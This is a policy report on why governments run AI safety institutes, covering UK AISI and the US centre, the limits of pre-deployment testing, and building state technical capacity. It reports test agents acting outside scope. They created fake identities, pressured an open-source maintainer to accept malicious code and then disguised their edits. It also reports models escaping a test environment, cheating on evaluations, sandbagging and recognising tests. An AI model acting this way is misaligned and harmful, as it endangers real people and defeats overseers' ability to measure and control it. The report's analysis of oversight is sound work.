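# Why a government might run an AI safety institute: state capacity, policymaker understanding and international collaboration

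## What is an AI safety institute, and how is it meant to make a difference?

An AI safety institute is a government body with its own technical staff that tests advanced artificial intelligence, researches its risks and advises the state. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set one up three months later. A year after the British institute was founded, its director (Ilott) and chief technology officer (Leung) wrote in *Our First Year* that there were ten such bodies in a new International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

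AI safety institutes are best known for testing new AI models before the public can use them. Their founders also wanted to build expertise inside the state, help ministers understand the technology, and develop a common approach with other governments.

### From taskforce to institute

The British institute began as a taskforce. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). That November, Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the government used the occasion to make the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce's researchers and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, moved to the new institute.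 Two of the taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and building up Britain's own AI capabilities, stayed with policy officials in the parent department.

The US Department of Commerce announced an American counterpart while its secretary, Gina Raimondo, was attending the summit. The announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that has long written technical standards. Its job was to develop standards and tests for AI models in support of an executive order that President Biden had signed that week, and the department promised from the outset that it would work with the British institute. The American institute was small at first, with around a dozen staff and $10 million in 2024, according to Araujo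 and colleagues.

Both governments have since renamed their institutes. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government that succeeded Sunak's, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He promised in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a statement that Parliament published as *AI Security Institute* (2025), he added that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. That is only partly right, because in 2023 the government had said the institute would probably test for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, among other things, and it now ruled out any focus on bias.

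The American change went further. On 3 June 2025, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The department kept voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers among the centre's tasks. It also told the centre to assess rival countries' systems and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The latter task is odd because the institute's founders had wanted it to align its work with that of those governments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and CAISI became CAISSI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Super Intelligence*). NIST's page for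 the renamed body, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six tasks as before, almost word for word. In this report, "the US centre" refers to the body under all three names.

### What the institutes can and cannot do

The institutes concentrate on frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The Bletchley Declaration, which the governments at the summit signed, applied the term "frontier" to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" and to some narrower systems that could cause harm. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now, so an institute's knowledge becomes outdated unless it keeps testing new models.

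An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what it will do once someone gets past its safeguards. Ilott and Leung describe several kinds. In automated benchmarks, the model answers hundreds of questions, which gives a quick measure of its abilities. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat, such as cyber-attack, work through scenarios with the model to see how much help it gives. In uplift studies, which resemble clinical trials, novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task with the help of AI, and researchers measure whether it gave them an advantage. UK AISI evaluated 16 models in these ways in its first year. Evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases the model is usually called pre-deployment testing.

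The institute does not approve models. Ilott and Leung wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates", and it takes no part in the decision to release a model. One reason is that an evaluation can miss abilities that a model has. Another is that the institute has no regulatory power. Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all had technical staff, a place inside government and a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, but that none of them could regulate. In their view, a small body of experts without formal powers can move faster and attracts fewer political fights. The main exception among comparable bodies is the European Union's AI Office, which does much of the same technical work but also enforces the EU's AI Act.

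An institute without legal powers depends on voluntary access to models, which developers choose to grant and may withdraw. Before the Bletchley summit, Sunak announced that leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce "priority access" to their models, and the government then sought the same for the institute. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the institute's official status probably helped, because a company that refuses a government request may invite tougher rules. By late 2024, ministers planned to put UK AISI on a statutory footing. Two years later, it still had no legal power to make companies share their models, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

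The goodwill of the developer's home government matters too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and UK AISI regained access only after 17 days. On 12 October, ministers confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that tests of the latest models had begun, and credited work with the developers "and the US Government".

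### Theories of change

A body that cannot give orders can make a difference only if other people read its findings, believe them and act differently as a result. Public policy specialists use the term "theory of change" for an explicit account of such a sequence and the assumption behind each step.

The idea comes from programme evaluation, the study of whether public programmes work (not the testing of AI models). Its best-known statement is *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, a 1995 paper by the sociologist Carol Weiss. Weiss wrote that "in a sense, all policy is theory", in that it predicts that if we do A, then B will follow. She was writing about American anti-poverty schemes so sprawling that a simple before-and-after measurement taught people little. She proposed that evaluators first write down, in as much detail as possible, how a programme's designers expected it to work, and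 then collect evidence on each step to see which ones failed.

Weiss used the example of a job-training course for disadvantaged young people, which she found rested on about fifteen assumptions. The young people must hear of the course, sign up and keep attending. The trainers must be good. Jobs must exist nearby, employers must hire the trainees, and the trainees must then stay. If each of fifteen steps held for nine people in ten, independently of the others, only about one in five would complete them all. Weiss reported that the best schemes of this kind raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 per cent.

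British officials now routinely learn this method. The UK government's guide to evaluation, the *Magenta Book*, sets out a theory of change in stages, from inputs (the resources committed and the activities they pay for) to outputs (what the programme delivers), outcomes (the early or medium-term results) and impact (the long-term result), with assumptions between the stages. The Evaluation Task Force's training material, *Developing a Theory of Change*, uses the example of a health service that tries to reduce blood pressure by texting patients to ask them to come in for a check. The inputs are money, staff and a list of phone numbers, and the activity is sending the messages. The output is messages that arrive. The outcomes are that patients attend and follow the doctor's advice, and the impact is lower blood pressure across the group. The assumptions are that the numbers are current, that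 patients read the message, and that the doctor knows the subject and gets on with the patient. The trainers ask officials to imagine that a network failure means only 5 per cent of patients receive the message. Blood pressure would hardly change, and anyone who looked only at that result might conclude that reminders do not work, even though most patients never received one.

The example also shows why counting outputs is not enough. A million messages sent and a number of models tested are both outputs, and neither establishes that anyone is healthier or safer.

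Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory based evaluation in practice*, reviewed six published evaluations that used this method. They found that the evaluators did not always connect their data to the theory they had set out, though the approach did expose unnecessary parts of programmes and changes midway along the chain. The method also does not show what would have happened anyway. A health service can compare patients who received a message with those who did not, but there is no Britain without an institute to use as a comparison, so judgements about an institute have to rest on how well the evidence supports each link in the chain.

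### What the British institute is for

The government first explained the institute's purpose in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, compared the release of ChatGPT to the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, which caught Western governments unprepared. The institute would begin with three functions: evaluating advanced systems, conducting basic research on AI safety, and passing information between developers, governments, researchers and the public.

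The department gave several reasons why a state should do this work. Developers ran most of the existing tests themselves, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests that bear on national security require secret knowledge that only governments hold. Companies had few clear ways to tell government what they knew, and competition law and trade secrets limited what they could tell one another, so a trusted intermediary might help. These reasons rested on a more general claim that governments could regulate AI well only if they understood it better than they did in 2023.

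Minimising surprise is a modest aim because it concerns only what the state knows. The institute could fully achieve it while companies kept releasing dangerous models, as long as ministers knew about them in advance. The benefit to the public depends on what ministers do with that knowledge, which the founding paper mostly took for granted.

*Our Research Agenda*, which the AI Security Institute published after changing its name, gives a later and more specific account. It lists three "routes to impact", each of which can be read as a short theory of change.

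The institute calls the first route state awareness. Staff share their findings with policymakers, who then make better-targeted decisions. This requires both technical capacity and policymaker understanding. Technical capacity means having the expert staff, tools, computing power and access to information needed to produce and interpret the findings. Policymaker understanding means that the ministers and senior officials who take the decisions grasp what the experts tell them. A government can have either without the other, for example if no minister consults its excellent scientists, or if an attentive minister hears about AI only from companies that sell it.

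The second route is international protocols. The institute turns its findings into standards and best practices, and tries to persuade developers and other governments to accept them. Ilott and Leung argued in 2024 that if the risks grow, countries will respond quickly only if they have already agreed which harms worry them and which methods of detecting those harms are valid. The United States matters most here because so many of the leading developers are American. The US government is also part of the first route, as UK AISI names it among the main audiences for its findings, along with the rest of the British government and its national security partners. Working with the US government is therefore a way both to inform American decisions and to agree common methods.

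On the third route, UK AISI acts as an independent technical partner to developers. It tests a model and reports a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, and the developer fixes the problem. This is the familiar pre-deployment testing, and of the three routes it has the fewest steps between the institute's work and its effect. It also relies on the developer both to hand over the model and to act on the result.

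A break in access would damage some of the three routes more than others. Work with a developer on an unreleased model would stop at once. Officials could still learn a good deal from models already on the market and from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. UK AISI tests both. Standards that the institute had already negotiated would stay in place, but it may have less influence in the next round of negotiations if its staff have not seen the newest systems.

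## Why is testing models before release not reason enough?

Finding a vulnerability before a model's release protects people only if several other things go right, and most of them are outside the institute's control. Pre-deployment testing is still the easiest part of an institute's work to explain. The UK government (2025) has defended its institute by saying that it already helps companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems come into wide use. That defence has some support, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI's pre-deployment tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities.

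### Five links and some arithmetic

A test can prevent harm only if the institute gets access to the model, has enough time with it, and draws out what it can really do. If the model is dangerous, the testers must recognise the danger and report it, and someone who can change the outcome, usually the developer, must act on the report.

Suppose that each of these five links holds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. This figure is invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. All five would hold about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵), so about two in three dangerous models would get past the system, even though each step looks fairly dependable on its own. If each link held 90 per cent of the time, all five would hold 59 per cent of the time. Making one link perfect and leaving the other four at 80 per cent would raise the total only from 33 to 41 per cent.

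The links are probably not independent. A developer that hands over its model early is also likely to allow more time for testing and to listen to the results, so the chain should hold more often for cooperative companies than the arithmetic implies. With an uncooperative company, several links may fail at once, and that company may be the one that most needs an outside check.

### Testing at its best

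The strongest recent evidence for testing comes from a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into without human help. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on a new range called Zero Energy. The institute's staff designed it to resemble a company network that security specialists had reviewed, and they planted no way in, so a model had to find its own.

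UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the test network on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also lists the conditions that helped the model: the institute had switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is good evidence of a jump in ability, but much weaker evidence about what a criminal could do to a well-defended company with the public version.

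OpenAI rates its models against thresholds that it sets itself, and the highest for cyber-attack is "Critical". OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", but said before releasing GPT-6 Astra that it could not rule out Critical for the new model. The Zero Energy results gave that caution some outside support, because both Astra models broke into a secured network without human help, which is close to what the definition describes. However, the test used one simulated network with nobody defending it, while the definition refers to many well-protected real systems.

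Here an expert body with nothing to sell checked a company's judgement about its own product, which is the standard reason given for having an institute. But OpenAI had voiced its concern about GPT-6 Astra months before the institute published, and a public version of GPT-6.2 Astra was already available by then. The institute may well have shared its findings with the company earlier. Still, the case is better evidence that an outside test can support a developer's warning than that it can change the mind of a developer who sees no danger.

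### Getting the model, and enough time with it

Access is currently good, at least from the leading companies. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that UK AISI was receiving recent core models before release from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (eWEEK, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). These three companies are only part of the industry, and they provide access voluntarily. The White House's request to American developers that September showed how quickly that access can stop.

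The kind of access an institute gets to a model matters as much as whether it gets access at all. Developers put filters around their models to detect and block misuse. Testing a model with its filters on shows how well the filters work, but may reveal little about what the model could do if someone got past them. UK AISI can have the filters switched off because the developers trust it, and the December result depended on this.

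The institute also needs time. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes delivering rigorous tests to tight timelines as a key challenge and sets out a system of three tiers for dealing with it:

| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days to run; one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
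| Standard | Tailored attempts to bring out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with uplift studies | Several weeks |

A worrying result in one tier triggers the tests in the next, so a model with worrying results throughout could need well over a month of work. This was a pilot scheme, and the institute's tools have improved since. But if the quick tests miss a danger, nobody orders the slower, more intensive ones, and UK AISI acknowledged that it did not yet know how far the quick tests could substitute for them.

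### What testers can miss

A successful attack in a test proves that the model can carry out that attack, but a failed one proves much less, because a better prompt, a different tool or another week of effort might have made the difference. Evaluations therefore establish a lower bound on a model's abilities, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) puts it. That bound is firm only for the kind of task tested, because it is unclear how far an ability seen in one setting will carry over to another.

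Test results also depend on how much computing power an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools over many steps, may use on a task. Most tests limit this. UK AISI found in the summer of 2026 that raising the limits changed the agents' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and even how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. A test may therefore produce a reassuring result only because it was short or allowed little computing power.

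Two capable testers can also form different impressions of the same model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for developers, reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In later tests by UK AISI, the same model defeated a reviewed network with no planted weakness on every attempt. The findings do not strictly conflict, since the two teams used different targets and the institute's setup error made its network easier to enter. But a minister who read only Irregular's report might have felt safer than one who read only the institute's.

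Models' behaviour is making testing harder. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating can make a score too high, because a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may get credit for a skill it didn't use. Scores can also be too low if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 the institute published a trial of ten methods for detecting it. A model would have to recognise tests to underperform only on them, and that looks feasible. When the institute put an open-source agent in a sealed test environment in April 2026, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, despite initial countermeasures.

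### From a result to a fix

Once testers have a result, they still have to decide whether it amounts to a danger. They cannot tell from a high score on questions about viruses alone how much easier the model would make it to start an epidemic. Because they cannot try the harmful act itself, they use safer tasks as stand-ins and then have to show that these are good substitutes. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it could not turn test results into risk assessments without studying in detail how an ability might lead to harm. It hoped eventually to define in advance which results would cross a danger threshold and should trigger action. Without such a threshold, a developer and an institute that accept the same results can still disagree about whether to delay a release.

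Fixing a problem may also be expensive. A developer can often repair a flaw in its safeguards at little cost, and has good reason to welcome the warning. But postponing a major release would reduce its revenue and perhaps lose it its lead over competitors, and UK AISI has no power to require a delay. Voluntary testing therefore probably works best when repairs are cheap, and most of the vulnerabilities that the government and its supporters cite are of this kind.

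But people other than developers can also act on a finding. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the December result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, told organisations that they must reassess their resilience now. That response did not require OpenAI to change anything, and a test after release could have prompted it just as well.

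### Dangers outside the testing window

Testing a model before release can miss risks that arise later. A developer may update the model, connect it to the web or let customers train it further, and outsiders may build software that makes it more capable than its developer did. UK AISI listed all of these in 2024 as reasons to test again after release. Other effects, such as those on people who rely on a chatbot for months, are hard to study in a two-week trial.

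Other risks arise during development, so an institute that first sees a model shortly before its launch is too late to address them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing one of its own cyber evaluations had broken out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and were looking for solutions to the test, eWEEK reports. The breach did not depend on any member of the public using a model. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) now acknowledges that risks are emerging during development, and that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage them.

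Open-weight models pose a different problem because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how long such models take to catch up with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. The lag was 4 to 7 months in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

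The institute got the lower figure from 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded novice to those needing a specialist with over ten years' experience. It gave each model five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. The upper figure came from a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, occasionally refused a task, and the testers overcame this by asking again. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

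These measurements cover two models in one field, and UK AISI warns that they do not predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that closed models have made since April 2026. If the lag does hold, much of what pre-deployment testing achieves will be temporary. Even if all five links held and a developer made its safeguards impossible to bypass, a comparable ability could still be free to download within half a year. Testing then gives defenders time to prepare, and its value depends on whether hospitals, banks and software firms use those months, which is much more a matter for governments than for the developer.

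### When the tests themselves cause harm

In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using 122 runs across seven models. It gave the agents open access to the internet, as a real attacker would have, and turned off the developers' misuse filters. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour and then found that agents had taken 19 actions outside the scope of the exercise since 25 July, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

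In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities, and used these to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious programs. One agent publicly offered to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

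The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. It conceded that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. It also accepted part of the blame. In some runs a faulty prompt implied that the task had no legitimate solution. The institute had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it was not monitoring the tests live. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models and had been slow to reconsider. However, the faulty prompt does not fully explain the agents' behaviour, because some did the same even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

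According to OpenAI, Irregular had an incident similar to UK AISI's, in which a configuration mistake gave tests internet access when they should have had none. Testing for dangerous abilities means getting models to use them, and the margin for error shrinks as models improve. A government that justifies its institute by its tests has to weigh this risk against their benefits.

UK AISI also lost time when it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations for about two months, which is a large part of the lead that closed models have over open ones. It announced at the start of October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its testing. By then, with help from the NCSC, it had tightened control of internet access, which staff must now justify for each test. It had also begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and had revised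 the design of its tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

The institute had not expected behaviour this severe, and might not have discovered it in a safer test. After the incident, it looked for the same behaviour in simulations. In September UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Would a law fix the problem?

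Supporters of testing can reply that much of this is an argument for giving the institute legal powers. If voluntary access is fragile, Parliament could make it compulsory. Britain debated the idea in 2026 without reaching a decision. In his July evidence, Narayan defended the voluntary system, citing the access the institute already had, but said that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. eWEEK reported in August, after the incident, that the government had still not committed to legislation, and suggested that more incidents involving real systems could strengthen the case for it.

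Some of the support comes from industry. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before deployment. UK AISI was more cautious that month, saying that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and would work with them on best practice that might later inform formal standards. This may reflect its dependence on developers' goodwill as much as its view of the merits of mandatory requirements.

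A well-drafted law could guarantee access and set a minimum period for testing. On the invented figures, making both links perfect would raise the chain's success rate from 33 to 51 per cent. If the law also required developers to act on serious findings, the rate would reach 64 per cent. The remaining failures would happen because testers did not get a model to show an ability or did not see what the ability meant, and preventing them depends on the quality of the staff and their methods.

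The law would be difficult to draft. eWEEK points out that Parliament would have to decide whether the duty covered only the underlying model or also the agent built on it, with its tools, passwords and permission to act. The law would also need to cover versions with the safeguards off. Otherwise a company could comply by handing over the product its customers use, and the institute would learn less than it does now, when companies give access voluntarily. A British law would also do little about a developer abroad that publishes its model's weights, because anyone in Britain could download the model whether or not the institute had seen it first.

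## How does an institute build technical capacity inside the state?

A law could require developers to hand over their models, but someone in government would still need to know what to do with them. In 2023 the British government had almost no one with that expertise. Ian Hogarth wrote that September, in the taskforce's first progress report, that the department had only one full-time researcher with frontier AI experience when he became the taskforce's chair in June. The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff, and it treats that growth as a goal in itself. Its job advertisement *Grants Manager* says its mission is to "strengthen state technical capacity" in AI security research.

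### What state capacity means

State capacity is a government's ability to get things done, as distinct from its legal right to do them. Much of the political science on it goes back to a 1984 essay by the sociologist Michael Mann, *The Autonomous Power of the State*, which distinguishes two kinds of power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without negotiating with anyone outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. A government can have a lot of one and little of the other. An absolute monarch could have a courtier executed on a whim but could not tax every peasant's income, whereas a modern democracy is constrained by courts and elections but taxes almost every pay packet.

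To tax wages, a government must know what people earn, set a rate and make employers pay. With AI, it similarly has to know what the models can do, decide how to respond and carry out the decision, for example by restraining a developer or protecting a hospital's computers.

An institute mainly supplies knowledge. It can advise ministers, who make the decisions, and it can help carry those decisions out, because rules about technology need technical content. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who spent most of 2024 at the US institute, gives the example of a law that requires digital watermarks. He argues in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that such a law has no effect until experts have worked out a technical standard for watermarking.

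A government can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models off the market. It lifted the ban by the end of the month, once Howard Lutnick was satisfied with the company's security plans. The department's own testing centre was not central to the dispute, according to Sizov (2026), *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, a Ukrainian account based on American press reports. The US government could clearly make and enforce a decision, but it is unclear how much that decision relied on its own technical staff. Britain, by contrast, has a large technical staff but no power to order a model off the market.

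### The argument for in-house experts

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued for in-house expertise two years before the first institutes existed. Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic, one of the companies that governments would be monitoring.

Governments know less about AI than the companies that develop it, and those companies release products faster than governments can follow. Facial recognition and deepfakes had already caught officials unprepared when Whittlestone and Clark predicted that, if governments did nothing, the gap would widen, new products would surprise policymakers, and hurried, ill-informed laws would follow. The release of ChatGPT 15 months later did surprise policymakers.

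Technical capacity includes access to information as well as expert staff, because a government could employ many excellent scientists and still not know what a company is training. *The Closing Window* (2026), which looks at how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. It proposes requiring developers to report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and stocks of hardware, and protecting employees who blow the whistle.

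Governments could try to buy technical knowledge from outside. Whittlestone and Clark thought that convening outside experts whenever a problem arose was too slow and haphazard, and that if the state did not measure AI, industry would pay for measurement that suited its own interests. They expected governments to subcontract much of the work, and they saw merit in bodies with close ties to the state, such as Britain's National Physical Laboratory. But they wanted governments to set the objectives and keep the core data and tools. The premise that bought-in advice cannot close the gap should therefore be narrowed to the claim that a department without its own experts cannot tell a good evaluation from a bad one, and so cannot choose its contractors well or question what they deliver.

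Whittlestone and Clark expected in-house staff to bring three benefits. Their work would fit policymakers' needs because the two groups would talk constantly, they could advise other parts of government on fast-moving technology, and the tools they built could serve new purposes later. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for the British institute and became its chief scientist, gives an example of the first benefit in *Reflections on AISI*. Within days of his arrival in April 2024, colleagues asked him to check the technical details of the Seoul commitments, in which 16 AI companies promised to identify and manage the risks of their models. A consultant could have done this only if an official had realised that the text needed checking. Irving adds that much of the institute's influence is behind the scenes, which makes it hard for outsiders to confirm.

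The last premise is that a government must have its experts before a crisis, because it cannot find them quickly once one has begun. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, suggests why in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*. During the Covid pandemic, the British state suspended its usual hiring rules to take on large numbers of people for its Test and Trace scheme. The commission distinguishes short-term needs like this from fields such as AI, where the civil service "simply struggles to recruit" at any time. A government can use emergency money to hire thousands of call handlers quickly, but not specialists whom AI companies also want.

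Some expertise takes years to build, but a small team can produce useful tests in well under a year. The US institute hired its first technical leaders in April 2024. By 19 November, working with the British institute, it had published an evaluation of a new Anthropic model, and a month later it published one of an OpenAI model. However, Ilott and Leung reported that building the British institute's test suites had taken thousands of hours, and new staff also need time to get security clearances and earn the confidence of officials who have never worked with them.

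An institute can build this capacity without seeing models before the public does. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to study systems that any customer could buy, and explicitly did not want them to seek privileged access. Their argument therefore still holds if companies stop giving governments early access, although experts who see only released models will learn of new dangers later.

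### How Britain hired its experts

Ordinary civil service rules made it hard to hire the people the institute wanted. A 2010 law requires departments to appoint staff on merit after a fair and open competition. Gisela Stuart, who leads the Civil Service Commission, reminded the heads of every department in a letter that the commission can make exceptions, with an initial approval of up to two years (Stuart, 2024). The institute asked the commission for help in 2024. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the institute's candidates as among the most sought-after in their fields, with firm expectations of how an employer should recruit them.

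In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, describes how it piloted "Class Approvals", which allow quicker hiring but keep interviews and oversight. He also explains that departments often hide applicants' names to prevent bias and ask every candidate the same questions, and that both practices can make it harder to spot rare technical talent. Hiding a researcher's name may also hide their published work, which is often the best evidence of ability in this field.

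The AI Security Institute has relaxed other customs as well. According to its recruitment pages, it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, while its other staff must meet the normal civil service nationality rules. It does not make candidates for non-technical posts use the rigid answer format common in civil service interviews. However, Wallich says that security vetting can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions, which may be where they are needed most.

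Pay is a weakness. The AI Security Institute's recent advertisement for its top job, *Director AISI*, offered between £100,000 and £162,500. Its *Strategy Lead* advertisement offered £54,415, plus a pension contribution of £15,764, for a post that required a deep understanding of how Whitehall works. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has brought top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector. Irving's account suggests that they are attracted by the chance to do serious research on catastrophic risks and by regular contact with senior decision-makers who want to understand AI.

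The institute can also offer scientists the computing power and funding their work needs. The AI Security Institute says it has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Tests run with too little computing power can make a model look safer than it is. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the institute, nearly twice its current annual budget.

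The institute's founders called it a start-up in government, meaning that it would be free of much normal procedure. In *Accurate Maps, Wrong Country*, Westgarth describes working elsewhere in Whitehall, as an official on computing and science policy, and repeatedly seeing brilliant people and proposals "ground to dust" by a system that at times seemed incapable of acting. Irving found that friction at the institute fell over time, because people who turn unusual freedoms into results tend to get more of them. Reformers now use the institute as a case study, and in *The Codemakers* Bektimirova interviewed Herbie Bradley, a former member of its technical staff, about its lessons for state capacity. But an exemption for one successful unit does not change how other departments hire, and it could disappear after a serious failure. Some procedures also exist for good reason, as the institute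 saw in July 2026, when its test agents acted against real people while nobody was monitoring them live.

The state's security agencies already had much of the knowledge the institute needs. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC. When the institute changed its name in 2025, the government said it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. Kyle (2025) gave the chair of the Commons science committee a list of dangers that included chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Police and security services know things about all of these that AI researchers do not. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, repeated that the institute works with the national security community.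 Ministers rarely say what this work involves. The best public evidence is that the NCSC helped the institute secure its tests after the July incident and issued public advice after the Zero Energy results in December.

### The American centre's thinner foundations

The American institute began with much less. Congress never established it in law or gave it its own funding, so the Commerce Department paid for it out of what Reich calls "couch change". Reich was among its first handful of staff. Stanford lent him to the institute and kept paying his salary, as American law allows universities and foundations to do. This arrangement brings in people the government could not otherwise afford, but they have jobs to go back to. Reich left after about nine months, partly because his sabbatical was running out.

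Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (March 2025) described the institute as still temporary and urged Congress to make it permanent, fund it adequately and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had promised to reintroduce a bill to establish it in law. The institute's budget has not grown since 2024. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still put it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Over those two years, models advanced enormously and became more expensive to test.

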